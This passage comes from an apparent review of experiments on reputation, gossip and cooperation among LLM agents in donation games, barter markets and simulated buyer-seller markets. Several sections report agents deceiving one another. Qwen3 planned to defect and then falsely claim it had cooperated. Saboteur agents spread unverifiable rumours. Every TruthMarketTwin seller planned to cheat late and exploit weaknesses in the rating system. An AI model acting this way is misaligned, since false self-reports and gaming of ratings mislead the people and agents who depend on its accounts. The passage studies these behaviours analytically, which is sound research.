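| Llama 4 Maverick, chat | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2, reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% |

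Gossip raised average donations across the eight models from about 2 to 31 out of 36. Every run had the same number of donor turns and no agent chose its partners, so this is a large increase in total cooperation.

Gossip also raised the average cooperation rate in a second game, in which both partners chose at once, from 12% to 65%, but results varied more across models. DeepSeek's reasoning model again reached 100%, while Llama 4 Maverick reached only 17%. GPT-4o Mini already cooperated 91% of the time without gossip, so it had little room to improve.

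### Why an agent that counts the future cooperates

A donor that defects saves c. If the recipient reports this and everyone then refuses to help a reported defector, the donor loses b each time it would have received help. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor γ, which is the weight an agent gives to a point in its next encounter relative to a point now. An agent that keeps cooperating and alternates between donating and receiving can expect

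$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

and an agent that defects can expect nothing. Cooperating is therefore better when γ is above c/b, the threshold that applied to fixed pairs in theory, which is 0.2 here. At the main test's γ of 0.99, cooperation is worth about 198 points. It is worth 2 points at γ = 0.5 and −0.5 at γ = 0.1.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* repeated the donation game with lower discount factors. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated 0% of the time at 0.1, 80% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.99. The figures for o4-mini were 1%, 97% and 98%. Both models came close to following the formula. GPT-4o Mini cooperated at least 99% of the time at all three discount factors, so its cooperation didn't depend on whether cooperating benefited it.

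This is the best evidence in these experiments that a reputation system can create an incentive for LLM agents. Agents could read the gossip at every discount factor, so the messages and the general talk of reputation can't explain why the two reasoning models stopped cooperating at 0.1. The test with a known last round supports the same conclusion but is less convincing, because its prompt nearly gave agents the answer by telling them to reason backwards from the end. Removing the game-theory hints from the open-ended version left average cooperation almost unchanged (86% with them, 83% without), though cooperation fell from 73% to 46% for Kimi-K2 and from 94% to 58% for Llama 4 Maverick.

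However, the agents had unusually favourable instructions. Their prompts described them as rational and far-sighted, stated the discount factor, and noted that a message might affect how others treated the donor later. An agent deployed to finish a single task might have no reason to care about its record afterwards. The formula also assumes that others will punish a reported defector. If everyone ignores the gossip, defecting is again the best choice.

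### How much the words add

The learning agents described earlier had trouble converging on what earned a good reputation and on whether to act on it. LLM agents can already interpret praise and criticism. To test how much this helps, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the prompt didn't say what the digits meant, cooperation averaged 43% across the eight models. When it said that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, the average was 77%, compared with 86% with full messages. For o4-mini, the explanation raised cooperation from 20% to 99%.

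Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a signal that everyone understands in the same way, which a plain score can provide. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* draws a stronger conclusion in favour of language, because four models cooperated noticeably less with the explained digits than with messages. But each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so chance could easily have produced each of the four gaps.

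Cooperation may depend more on who writes the record than on how detailed it is. When donors could add their own accounts of what they had done, average cooperation fell to 58%. Qwen3 fell from 69% to 0% and Kimi-K2 from 73% to 22%. In one reflection, Qwen3 wrote that it could defect in the first round and claim to have cooperated, since later agents would struggle to weigh one report against the other. DeepSeek's reasoning model still cooperated and reported truthfully every time.

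Some messages were false even in the ordinary version, where only recipients wrote them. Gemini praised a defector for cooperating, and Qwen3 accused a cooperator of defecting. Most of the models still coped with two planted agents that always defected, praised each other and smeared everyone else. The ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience and usually earned more than the attackers.

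In another test, agents cooperated less with a planted defector as reports about it accumulated. Each refusal directly lowers total cooperation, and the threat of refusal can't deter an agent that always defects.

### Reviews in a small market

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also tested gossip in the form of customer reviews, in a market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller offers high or low quality, and a buyer orders a customised product for 3 points, orders a standard one for 1 point, or declines to buy. High quality costs the seller 1 point to make. The payoffs per sale are as follows, with the seller's first.

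| | Buyer orders customised | Buyer orders standard |
|---|---|---|
| Seller offers high quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Seller offers low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

On a standard order, better quality moves one point from the seller to the buyer and leaves the total at 2. Higher quality adds value only on customised orders, where the total rises from 3 to 5. Quality in a market could therefore improve a lot while the combined total barely rises.

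The effect of reviews varied by model. With reviews, DeepSeek's reasoning sellers offered high quality 99% of the time, up from 11%, and buyers ordered customised products 95% of the time, up from 8%. The combined payoff rose from 2.12 to 4.84, close to the maximum of 5. Kimi-K2's sellers also reached 99%, up from 26%, but its buyers still ordered customised products only 38% of the time. For o4-mini, reviews hardly changed sellers' behaviour, since they already offered high quality 82% of the time, but customised orders rose from 27% to 72%.

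| Model | Seller's payoff, without and with reviews | Buyer's payoff, without and with reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 1.13, 1.22 | 0.96, 2.17 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.06, 0.87 | 0.97, 1.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.29, 1.04 | 0.75, 1.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.96, 0.81 | 0.92, 1.86 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.05, 0.76 | 1.17, 2.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 1.06, 1.91 | 1.06, 2.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.81, 1.50 | 1.18, 2.18 |
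| o4-mini | 0.72, 1.61 | 2.01, 2.49 |

Buyers gained with every model, and the combined payoff rose with every model except GPT-4o Mini. Sellers earned less in four of the eight markets, because they paid for better quality without getting enough customised orders in return. Reviews can evidently raise the combined payoff while making the reviewed sellers worse off, and in an open marketplace those sellers might leave.

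This is the only experiment here in which sorting may have been possible. According to its description, buyers select a seller. But according to the prompts, agents are matched and never meet the same partner twice, and the buyer decides only what to order. If the prompts reflect how the experiment was run, the gains came from incentives and conditioning alone.

### Selection over generations

An older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), added selection. LLM agents played a donor game over several generations, and successful agents passed on their strategies. Cooperation rose over the generations for only one of the three models tested, all from 2024.

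*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* points out that these agents had central access to information about others' interactions, and that the game had a fixed length, so self-interested agents should have defected throughout. The rise in cooperation must have come partly from the model's own inclinations, which selection could strengthen or weaken. Since the result differed so much between models of the same year, it is weak evidence about current ones. A rise over generations is an effect of reputation only if the same selection without records doesn't produce it.

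### Language models as judges

Platforms might use language models to assign reputations as well as to act on them. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro assign reputations in a three-player game where each player decides whether to contribute to a shared pool. The prompt gave each player's standing and what one of them had done, and the model approved or disapproved. The researchers gave the actions neutral labels and ran each case 50 times.

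Wei and colleagues first worked out which norms could support cooperation in theory. In the 128 most successful combinations of norm and strategy, a player in good standing contributes if both others are in good standing and withholds if exactly one of them isn't. Withholding to punish one defector also penalises the innocent third player, because a pool can't exclude anybody. If 90% of the population is in good standing, 18% of players will have exactly one partner in bad standing.

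The models' judgments were close to image scoring. They approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation. Telling them which norms are known to work with two players, or that the aim was to keep cooperation going and resist free riders, made them more likely to excuse withholding when both other players were in bad standing, but they seldom excused it when only one was.

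The models are lenient with agents that help defectors and harsh with agents that refuse to, so Wei and colleagues are only half right to call them overly forgiving. Judging agents this way could well raise total cooperation in the short run, since any refusal damages an agent's standing. Over time it has the weakness of image scoring described earlier, because agents can protect their scores by helping defectors.

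A stricter judge also has risks. In 12 of the 128 combinations, a population with too many bad reputations could get stuck with nearly everyone in bad standing, because agents had almost no way to recover. Occasional undeserved good marks can help a population escape, while false bad marks make getting stuck more likely, so an operator choosing a model as a judge would want to know both error rates.

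The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* were lenient too. In the game where both partners chose at once, reasoning models responded to defection in a negative tone only 43% of the time, and chat models 38%. This leniency may not matter much there, since later partners can still learn what happened from a neutral message.

### Group labels as second-hand reputations

An agent with no record of its own may still belong to a group that has one. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made one-off decisions, each in a fresh session with no memory of the others. The agent had no reputation to protect in these decisions, so any effect of the earlier rounds on them was conditioning.

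When agents had to give all ten points away, the total was fixed and favouritism could only reallocate it. A group name alone produced a large bias, with a median of about 6 points among the models that showed a strong effect. When agents could keep points, the bias from the name shrank to about 2 points. The history of earlier rounds then mattered more, adding between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested. That history also affected how agents treated strangers with one of the group names.

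The history concentrated agents' giving on their own group and also increased it overall. Without the history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With it, they kept at most 2.8, apart from two models that hardly reacted. But each point given was worth one point to the recipient, so the extra giving didn't raise the combined payoff as it would in a donation game.

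Chen attributes the favouritism to imitation. When the groups in the log treated each other equally, the bias almost disappeared, and when an agent's own group had favoured the other group, the bias reversed. An individual's record could also override the group's. Given a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider, eleven models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the member of their own group. Individual scores might therefore reduce favouritism among capable agents, but agents would still judge newcomers without a score by the reputation of whatever group they appeared to belong to.

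Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split their points almost evenly whatever had happened in the earlier rounds. But Astra showed strong favouritism when Chen replaced its history with a scripted one in which the groups were sharply divided, so its even splits may depend on how divided the groups have been. For smaller models, the size of the history effect also depends on the prompt. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's effect from 3.77 points to about zero.

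## Language-model experiments: agents that choose or drop partners

In most of the experiments so far, LLM agents had to interact with the partners the experimenter assigned. Agents that can choose or drop partners may use reputations to sort themselves, and some may end up without partners. A high cooperation rate is then harder to interpret because it may leave out those agents.

### How RepuNet works

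RepuNet is a reputation system in which LLM agents rate each other in writing and decide whom to stay in contact with. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it on groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). The agents start with no links. A link from one agent to another means the first is willing to deal with the second again.

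After an encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation and grades it. The prompts appear in a longer version of the paper, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), *A Reputation System for Large Language Model-based Multi-agent Systems*. They instruct the agent to consider the partner's trustworthiness, willingness to help and competence, and to spread a total weight of 1 over five grades from very bad to very good. RepuNet stores the result as a number from −1 to 1. The agent also rates itself, based on its character description and how it has just behaved. If it already has a rating for itself or the partner, it revises that rating. It then decides whether to make, keep or cut its link to the partner.

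An agent can also gossip about the partner to one of its contacts. The listener summarizes the gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much past gossip has seemed unreliable. It then updates its rating of the absent agent and may cut its link to that agent. Gossip can't create a link between agents that have never met.

### Three scenarios and four conditions

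Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in three scenarios. In the first, agents play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in *SODE*. In the second, agents talk in pairs and decide whether to join a voluntary energy-saving program, and they can change their decision every five rounds. In the third, a trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, it chooses how much to invest, the money doubles, and the trustee either keeps the agreement or breaks it.

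Agents in the control condition had the same kind of character descriptions and memory and could also form a network, but they didn't rate anyone or gossip. One further condition removed only the gossip, and another only the ratings. The table gives the average rates, over the last five rounds of five runs, of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, participation in the energy program and successful investments.

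| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy program | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings, no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, no ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% when they removed the ratings, but their figures for that condition are between 26% and 46%. These figures also varied widely between runs, with a margin of ±34 percentage points in the investment scenario. The evidence for a difference between the full system and the control is much stronger. In the prisoner's dilemma, this difference also held for two other models, Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cooperation was 95% for both with RepuNet, compared with 10% and 25%, respectively, without it.

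Snapshots from one run of each scenario show how the networks developed. With RepuNet, highly rated agents in the prisoner's dilemma and the energy program formed dense clusters, and low-rated agents had few or no links. In the investment scenario, a cluster grew until it included all 20 agents, who by then all had good ratings. Without RepuNet, agents in the energy program formed links with almost anyone, and the investment network fragmented as trustees broke their agreements.

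### Does the total rise?

A system that only reallocates cooperation would probably produce a cluster of cooperators and a few isolated defectors. But if every agent kept playing and behaved as before, sorting would not change the number of cooperative acts, and the cooperation rate would stay at 9%. Without a change in behavior, RepuNet could raise the rate to 93% only by removing nearly all the defections from the count.

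Whether that happened depends partly on how the isolated agents were treated. Ren and colleagues don't say whether an agent without a partner in a round still counts in the denominator, or report how many encounters each agent had. All agents start without links, so unlinked agents must be able to meet somehow. In the investment scenario, RepuNet paired agents at random half the time and by reputation the other half, which may have given unpopular agents some interactions. Ren and colleagues don't say whether an isolated agent could still be drawn at random, so their results can't rule out a participation effect.

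A hypothetical case shows how much the missing information could matter. The character descriptions made ten agents self-interested and ten altruistic. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma cooperation rate covers only agents with partners, and nine of the self-interested agents have none. If the altruists always cooperate and the remaining self-interested agent always defects, the rate is 10/11, or 91%. RepuNet could therefore get close to its 93% without any self-interested agent cooperating more.

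Even in that case, the group would perform ten cooperative acts per round. The control group performed at most 1.8, assuming each of its 20 agents acted once per round and 9% of those acts were cooperative. RepuNet's total would be lower than the control's only if fewer than two agents were still playing each round. An increase in total cooperation therefore looks very likely, although it could be from about 8 to 17 acts per round in these two cases.

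The altruistic agents must also have changed their behavior to produce the gain. Overall cooperation without RepuNet was 9%, so they cooperated in at most 18% of their own actions, whatever their descriptions told them to do. They probably stopped cooperating after self-interested partners exploited them. Under RepuNet, they could drop such partners, so sorting would have kept them cooperating with the others. The same combination of sorting and conditioning recovered 20 cooperative acts in the 100-agent example.

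### Did the self-interested agents change?

The energy program shows more clearly how the self-interested agents behaved. Each agent decides for itself whether to take part, and Ren and colleagues describe the participation rate as a proportion of agents. If all 20 agents count, the 85% rate with RepuNet means that 17 took part. Only ten were altruistic, so at least seven self-interested agents must have joined. Without RepuNet, only about four agents, of either kind, took part.

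Reallocation can't explain this result either. Saving energy benefits the whole community, including isolated agents, so links affect whom an agent talks to but not who benefits from its participation. Each additional participant therefore adds to total cooperation. The one complication is that an isolated agent might have no further conversations and so no occasion to revise its decision. That could keep some agents from changing their decisions, but it couldn't raise the number of participants from four to 17.

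In the prisoner's dilemma, the same arithmetic works if every agent acts equally often. The altruists can account for at most 50 of the 93 percentage points, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated in at least 86% of their actions. However, Ren and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, and the calculation fails if the least cooperative agents had fewer encounters. The investment figure is even harder to interpret because they don't explain whether a proposal the investor turns down counts as a failure or is excluded. Still, the snapshot in which all agents had good ratings suggests that self-interested trustees came to honor their agreements in that run.

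### Ratings that stay private

Shared reputations may not have caused the increase in total cooperation. The condition with ratings but no gossip comes within 2 to 4 percentage points of the full system in every scenario. In that condition, each agent bases its ratings only on its own encounters and can't share them. Such ratings are more like a written memory of how each partner behaved than a reputation score, and acting on them is direct reciprocity.

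With only 20 agents, repeat encounters were common. If partners were assigned at random each round in the 100-round investment scenario, any two agents would meet about five times, and agents that chose each other would meet more often. Agents therefore had little need to learn about their partners from others.

The control agents had a record of their past interactions too, so memory alone doesn't explain the result. RepuNet agents also had to turn these interactions into explicit judgments of their partners and themselves. After each encounter, an agent rated its own trustworthiness and willingness to help, which may have reminded it to act that way, much as moral wording in a prompt made GPT-5.2 more cooperative. Ren and colleagues didn't test agents that rated only their partners, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the self-ratings.

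Gossip mattered more when agents had no ratings. It raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 9% to 46%, although the wide margins make the size of the gain uncertain. Its small effect alongside ratings may also stem from what agents chose to pass on. A sentiment classifier rated 90% of the gossip in the energy program as positive, and praise does little to identify free riders. Ren and colleagues conclude that LLM agents, unlike people, prefer positive gossip. But by the end 85% of the agents were taking part, so they may have had little to complain about.

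Agents can choose their contacts in all four conditions, so the experiment can't separate how ratings affect agents' treatment of a partner from how they affect which partners agents meet. Separating the two would require a condition with ratings and gossip but randomly assigned partners. If cooperation stayed near 93% in that condition, choosing partners would add little, whereas a drop would mean that the ratings depend on partner choice to work.

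### A barter market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) attribute RepuNet's success in the energy program to agents' ability to cut links to defectors. RepuNet's experiments don't support that explanation, because the control agents also formed and lost links. Ng and Shen's simulation comes closer to testing it by comparing two markets with scores, one with fixed links and one where agents can change their links.

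In their market, 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents trade for 200 rounds. Each agent can produce one of three goods and needs only the other two. A unit costs 1 point to make and is worth 3 points to an agent that needs it, so handing it over is equivalent to cooperating in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. There is no money. One agent proposes a swap, and the other can accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and delivering nothing. A fifth of each agent's stock spoils every round, so agents can't protect themselves by hoarding.

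The prompt tells agents that they have no loyalty to others, no obligation to cooperate and no goal except their own total utility. Each agent can trade only with a fixed set of seven to nine neighbors. It can send these neighbors private messages and broadcast to the whole market. In every condition, it sees a summary of all its past dealings with each partner and details of the last five rounds.

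The market starts with just honest agents, where "honest" means only that they are not programmed to defect. Ng and Shen then add hostile agents that defect on every trade: four at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight more at round 151. By the end, 16 of the 34 agents are hostile.

In the reputation condition, everyone can see a score for every agent in the market. Scores start at 1 and change after each trade:

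$$\text{new score} = 0.9 \times \text{old score} + 0.1 \times \text{latest outcome}$$

The latest outcome is 1 for a successful trade and 0 for a defection. An agent with a perfect record therefore drops to 0.9 after one defection and needs seven successful trades to get back above 0.95.

Hostile newcomers benefit from starting with a perfect score. Each defection removes only a tenth of their current score, so they still have 0.53 after six. A newcomer also has the same score as an agent with a long clean record, although the raw trade counts displayed next to the scores differ. A lower starting score would reduce this problem, but it would also disadvantage honest newcomers.

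### Scores with fixed and changeable neighbors

In a third condition, agents still see the reputation scores, but they can also cut links to neighbors and request new ones. The table gives honest agents' average utility, summed over the rounds in each stage.

| Rounds | Hostile agents | Communication only | Scores, fixed neighbors | Scores, changeable neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 318 | 283 | 339 |
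| 51–100 | 4 | 310 | 306 | 342 |
| 101–150 | 8 | 298 | 259 | 335 |
| 151–200 | 16 | 283 | 256 | 336 |
| Total | | 1,209 | 1,105 | 1,352 |

Adding scores to a fixed network lowered honest agents' utility by 9%. When agents had scores and could change neighbors, honest agents' utility was 12% higher than with communication alone and 22% higher than with scores and fixed neighbors. Comparing only the two conditions with scores would make the freedom to change partners look nearly twice as valuable, because part of the 22% gain makes up for the loss under fixed neighbors.

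Unsurprisingly, the scores didn't help much in the fixed network. Theory predicts that scores add only a small benefit when partners already know each other and can reciprocate directly. The communication-only market had 12,563 trades over 200 rounds, or about 63 per round. With an average of 25 agents, including the hostile ones, each agent took part in about five trades per round. Each had only seven to nine neighbors, so it would soon have traded with most of them. This doesn't explain why the scores did harm. Agents may have rejected useful trades because of a neighbor's score, but Ng and Shen don't test this.

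Agents that could change neighbors could act on what they knew. As hostile agents arrived, honest agents' utility fell by 11% between the first and last stages with communication only, and by 10% with scores and fixed neighbors. With changeable neighbors, it hardly moved. Cutting off a hostile agent loses no cooperation, because that agent never delivers any goods. In the 100-agent example, by contrast, shutting out low scorers eliminated five cooperative acts, because those agents still cooperated occasionally.

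The experiment had no condition in which agents could change neighbors but saw no scores. An honest agent remembers who cheated it and could cut those links without seeing a score, so reputation may have contributed little to the 12% gain. Scores could still have helped agents choose new neighbors, about whom they knew nothing. New links may also have given agents more potential partners, and so more trades.

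The utility figures only partly show whether total cooperation rose. There were no hostile agents during the first 50 rounds, so honest agents' utility was the utility of the whole market. It was 11% lower with scores and fixed neighbors than with communication only, and 7% higher with scores and changeable neighbors. After round 50, the figures exclude whatever the hostile agents gained. Honest agents could then do better by keeping goods from defectors, even if they cooperated no more often than before.

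Ng and Shen don't report total trades or defections for the two conditions with scores, or total defections for the communication-only market. Those counts would help, though more trades wouldn't necessarily mean more cooperation. A market with a mediator, a neutral party that carries out a swap if both sides agree to use it, had only 8,330 trades but a total utility of 1,556. That is about 3.4 points of honest utility per trade, against 1.7 with communication only. A completed one-for-one swap creates 4 points if both agents use what they receive, so many trades in the communication-only market probably failed or produced little.

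Each condition also had only one run, so differences of around 10% may be due to chance. In a later test of the mediated market, Ng and Shen replaced the simple hostile agents with language models instructed to sabotage the others, and honest agents' utility rose by 14%. They suggest that the saboteurs accidentally made the market more active, but the increase may also reflect variation between runs. The steady utility across all four stages when neighbors could change is better evidence than the 12% difference in totals.

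### Rumors between honest agents

More skillful saboteurs did reduce cooperation. The most effective ones cited real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a trader was saving its best offers for someone else. They also wasted honest agents' time with attractive proposals that ended in defection. Trades between honest agents fell 29% in rounds 51 to 100, from 1,912 to 1,367.

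The loss of cooperation is easy to see in this case because the missing trades were between agents that were not hostile. Ng and Shen found that honest agents tended to ignore accusations contradicted by the public record of trades. A score based on completed trades would be similarly hard to fake, but agents couldn't use it to refute a rumor about another agent's intentions. If agents are free to drop partners, a false rumor might end a good partnership, although the experiment didn't test the attack on agents that could change neighbors.

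### Choosing partners by their descriptions

Sorting by reputation depends on agents paying attention to reputations when they choose partners. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tested what else might influence that choice. They gave an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 a task and asked it to choose one of six partners. They told it that all six had the same model, abilities, tools, knowledge, speed and cost, and differed only in personality and working style. Each partner's description included a strength and a drawback. The researchers randomized the names and the order of the list.

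In 150 trials, the agent chose the organized, disciplined candidate 103 times, the imaginative one 33 times and the anxious, vigilant one 14 times. It never chose the other three. If personality made no difference, it would have chosen each candidate about a sixth of the time. Its choice depended heavily on the task. It chose the imaginative candidate for every creative assignment and the organized one for 97% of the planning assignments. The agent seems to have treated personality as a sign of ability, even though the prompt ruled out any difference in ability.

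In 375 trials, including 225 in which the choosing agent had a personality of its own, the agent never chose the candidate described as "very warm, cooperative, and accommodating". Random choice would have selected this candidate about 62 times.

The description was about being agreeable, so this doesn't mean that language models avoid partners who cooperate in the sense used here. Its drawback was a reluctance to voice disagreement, which could be a problem in a colleague. The organized candidate "reliably finishes what it starts", which is arguably closer to what a buyer wants to know about a seller's conduct. The agent had strong preferences among the candidates even though all six descriptions were just claims and none of the candidates had a record.

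A marketplace that shows both profiles and scores could therefore sort agents less by conduct than its designers expect. Suppose that agents in the 100-agent example choose by profile in a share s of cases, that profiles are unrelated to conduct, and that choosing by score always pairs agents of the same type. The excess chance of meeting one's own type is then 1 − s. The cooperative type earns more only if this exceeds c/b, or one third, so agents must choose by profile in fewer than two-thirds of cases. Errors in the scores would lower that limit.

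Wang and colleagues also found little sign that agents prefer partners like themselves. Agents with a personality chose a matching partner in 11% of trials, less than the 17% expected by chance. Organized agents, for example, often chose an imaginative or vigilant partner to make up for what they lacked. If this carries over to real marketplaces, agents won't cluster by personality, and any sorting by conduct will have to come from the records. The experiment used only one model and never tested an attractive profile against a bad record, so it can't show how easily a score would override a description.

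RepuNet's ratings could have the same weakness, because they combine a partner's conduct with its competence, and agents also consult their own character descriptions when deciding on links. But agents that cooperated more had clearly higher ratings in all three of its scenarios. RepuNet's agents had dealt with each other or heard from others who had, whereas Wang and colleagues' agent had only a few lines of text to judge from.

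## Simulated marketplaces with buyers and sellers

In the barter market, an agent could see straight away whether its partner had delivered, but buyers often know less. A buyer may discover only after paying that a product is poor, and may never find out whether a repair or medical treatment was needed. Cooperation in these markets means delivering the advertised quality, diagnosing honestly or, where the buyer judges the work, paying for it in full.

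Buyers can also leave, and one seller can often serve several of them, so the participation effect can be larger. A score may bring in buyers who would otherwise stay away, or move buyers from a dishonest seller to an honest one. Honest sales then increase even if no seller behaves differently.

### A market for diagnoses

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't fully judge even after using them. Four sellers, called experts, compete for four buyers, and all the agents run on GPT-5.1. Each buyer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer. Each expert posts a price for each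 treatment, and each buyer then picks an expert or stays out and gets 1.6.

An expert can cheat in three ways. Under-treatment means using the cheap treatment on a big problem, over-treatment means using the expensive one on a small problem, and overcharging means billing the cheap treatment at the expensive price. Overcharging only moves money from buyer to expert. Under-treatment turns a combined gain of 4 into a loss of 2, and over-treatment cuts a gain of 8 to 4. If experts under-treat a share u of big problems and over-treat a share o of small ones, the average combined income per treated buyer is

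$$6 - 3u - 2o$$

The experts worked under one of four instructions. Default experts were given no objective, and self-interested experts were told to maximise their own payoff. Inequity-averse experts were told to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and efficiency-loving experts were told to maximise the pair's total payoff.

When agents met only once and no rule constrained the experts, default and self-interested experts always intended to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Buyers entered only the market with efficiency-loving experts, whose prices were ruinously low. When experts were legally liable for solving the buyer's problem, all buyers entered.

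Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each condition. In the condition they call reputation, experts kept the same label throughout, so a buyer could recognise an expert that had treated it before. Otherwise the labels changed every round. Buyers never saw how an expert had treated anyone else, so the experiment tests direct reciprocity under partner choice, not a shared score. The table shows income per agent per round for buyers and experts in markets with no rules against cheating. The first figure in each cell is without recognition and the second is with it.

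| Experts | Buyers treated | Under-treatment of big problems | Over-treatment of small problems | Overcharging | Expert's income | Buyer's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 77%, 88% | 100%, 87% | 0%, 0% | 62%, 100% | 2.04, 2.17 | 1.61, 2.87 |
| Self-interested | 67%, 78% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 99%, 95% | 1.31, 1.57 | 2.50, 0.87 |
| Inequity-averse | 100%, 99% | 2%, 5% | 26%, 25% | 4%, 21% | −0.01, 0.93 | 5.55, 4.42 |
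| Efficiency-loving | 100%, 100% | 6%, 3% | 9%, 32% | 7%, 7% | −0.82, −1.06 | 6.23, 6.42 |

The instruction mattered far more than recognition did. Still, recognition led efficiency-loving experts to under-treat slightly less but over-treat almost a third of small problems, up from 9%. By the formula above, this change lowers combined income per buyer from 5.63 to 5.26. A buyer can detect under-treatment, because the problem remains, but not over-treatment, because the expensive treatment always works. An expert can therefore protect its reputation by over-treating, though the experiment doesn't test whether that was the reason.

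### Conduct, choice of expert and luck

Every expert decided how it would treat and charge each buyer before the buyers chose an expert. The experts' conduct, meaning what all of them intended to do, can therefore be compared with what buyers received, which also depends on which experts they picked.

Recognition lowered default experts' intention to under-treat by about 6 percentage points and their intention to overcharge by about 2. The under-treatment buyers received fell by 13 points, so roughly half of that improvement came from buyers going to experts who under-treated less. The overcharging buyers met rose from 62% to 100% even though experts intended slightly less of it, so the increase probably reflects which experts had customers.

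The same gap appears among inequity-averse experts. Recognition raised their intended over-treatment by about 22 points, but buyers received no more of it. A single expert often treated three or four of the buyers in a market, so a few unusual experts could easily shift the delivered rates. When a rule made experts charge for the treatment they actually gave, recognition cut inequity-averse experts' intended over-treatment by about 29 points but raised their intended under-treatment by about 13.

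With self-interested experts, recognition cut the market's income from 15.2 to 9.8 per round, and with default experts it raised income from 14.6 to 20.2. Erlei and Meub conclude that the effect of reputation reverses between the two, but their own averages suggest that the mix of small and large problems explains the difference. A market with more small problems earns more whatever its experts do. The design called for half of the problems to be small. Buyers' incomes, the prices they paid and the rate of under-treatment imply that, with self-interested experts, about 69% of treated problems were small without recognition and 47% with it. With default experts, the shares were about 63% and 73%.

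Applying the formula to an even mix of problems, and keeping the published rates of cheating and participation, gives much smaller differences:

| Experts | Published market income, without and with recognition | Income at an even mix, without and with recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 14.6, 20.2 | 10.7, 12.7 |
| Self-interested | 15.2, 9.8 | 10.1, 10.8 |
| Inequity-averse | 22.2, 21.4 | 21.7, 21.3 |
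| Efficiency-loving | 21.7, 21.4 | 22.5, 21.0 |

The flip disappears in these figures. Recognition helps a little where experts cheat by default and hurts slightly where they already mean well. Of the gain of 2 with default experts, roughly 0.6 came from better conduct, 0.8 from buyers going to experts who cheated less, and 0.6 from more buyers taking part. Total cooperation rose, but better conduct accounts for less than a third of the increase.

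### Buyers that do not punish

Buyers who can recognise an expert can punish that expert by going elsewhere, but these buyers rarely did. When the experts were self-interested and recognisable, the four buyers in a market together earned 55 over 16 rounds. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. Erlei and Meub find that buyers looked mostly at prices and entered once prices were low enough, without considering what an expert would gain by cheating at those prices.

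This gives experts little reason to be honest, and low prices weaken the incentive further. Buyers paid an average of 4.6 to default experts they could recognise, and treating an even mix of problems honestly costs 4. A returning customer is worth about 0.6 per visit to an honest expert, while under-treating a single big problem saves 4. The expert would have to expect to lose at least seven later visits for honesty to be more profitable, and the game lasts only 16 rounds. To make honesty worthwhile, buyers would need to punish dishonesty reliably and pay enough that losing a customer would significantly reduce an expert's profit.

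People do somewhat better in the same game. In the 2011 laboratory experiment that the simulation is modelled on, letting buyers recognise sellers reduced under-treatment from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%.

### Ratings with nothing behind them

Public ratings do no better than private memory if buyers ignore them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation called TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. Sellers choose the quality they make and the quality they advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality and the seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, but learn the true quality only after buying.

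An honest sale gives the buyer and seller 4 each if the product is high-quality and 1 each if it is low-quality. When a seller passes off a low-quality product as high-quality, the seller gains 6 and the buyer loses 4. Low-quality products also cost less to make, so in one round a seller could make nine, sell them as high-quality and earn 54, or make four high-quality products, sell them honestly and earn 16.

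Before they acted, sellers answered questions about whether they planned to exploit known weaknesses of rating systems. Every seller planned to cheat towards the end, when ratings would no longer matter. The other plans were less common:

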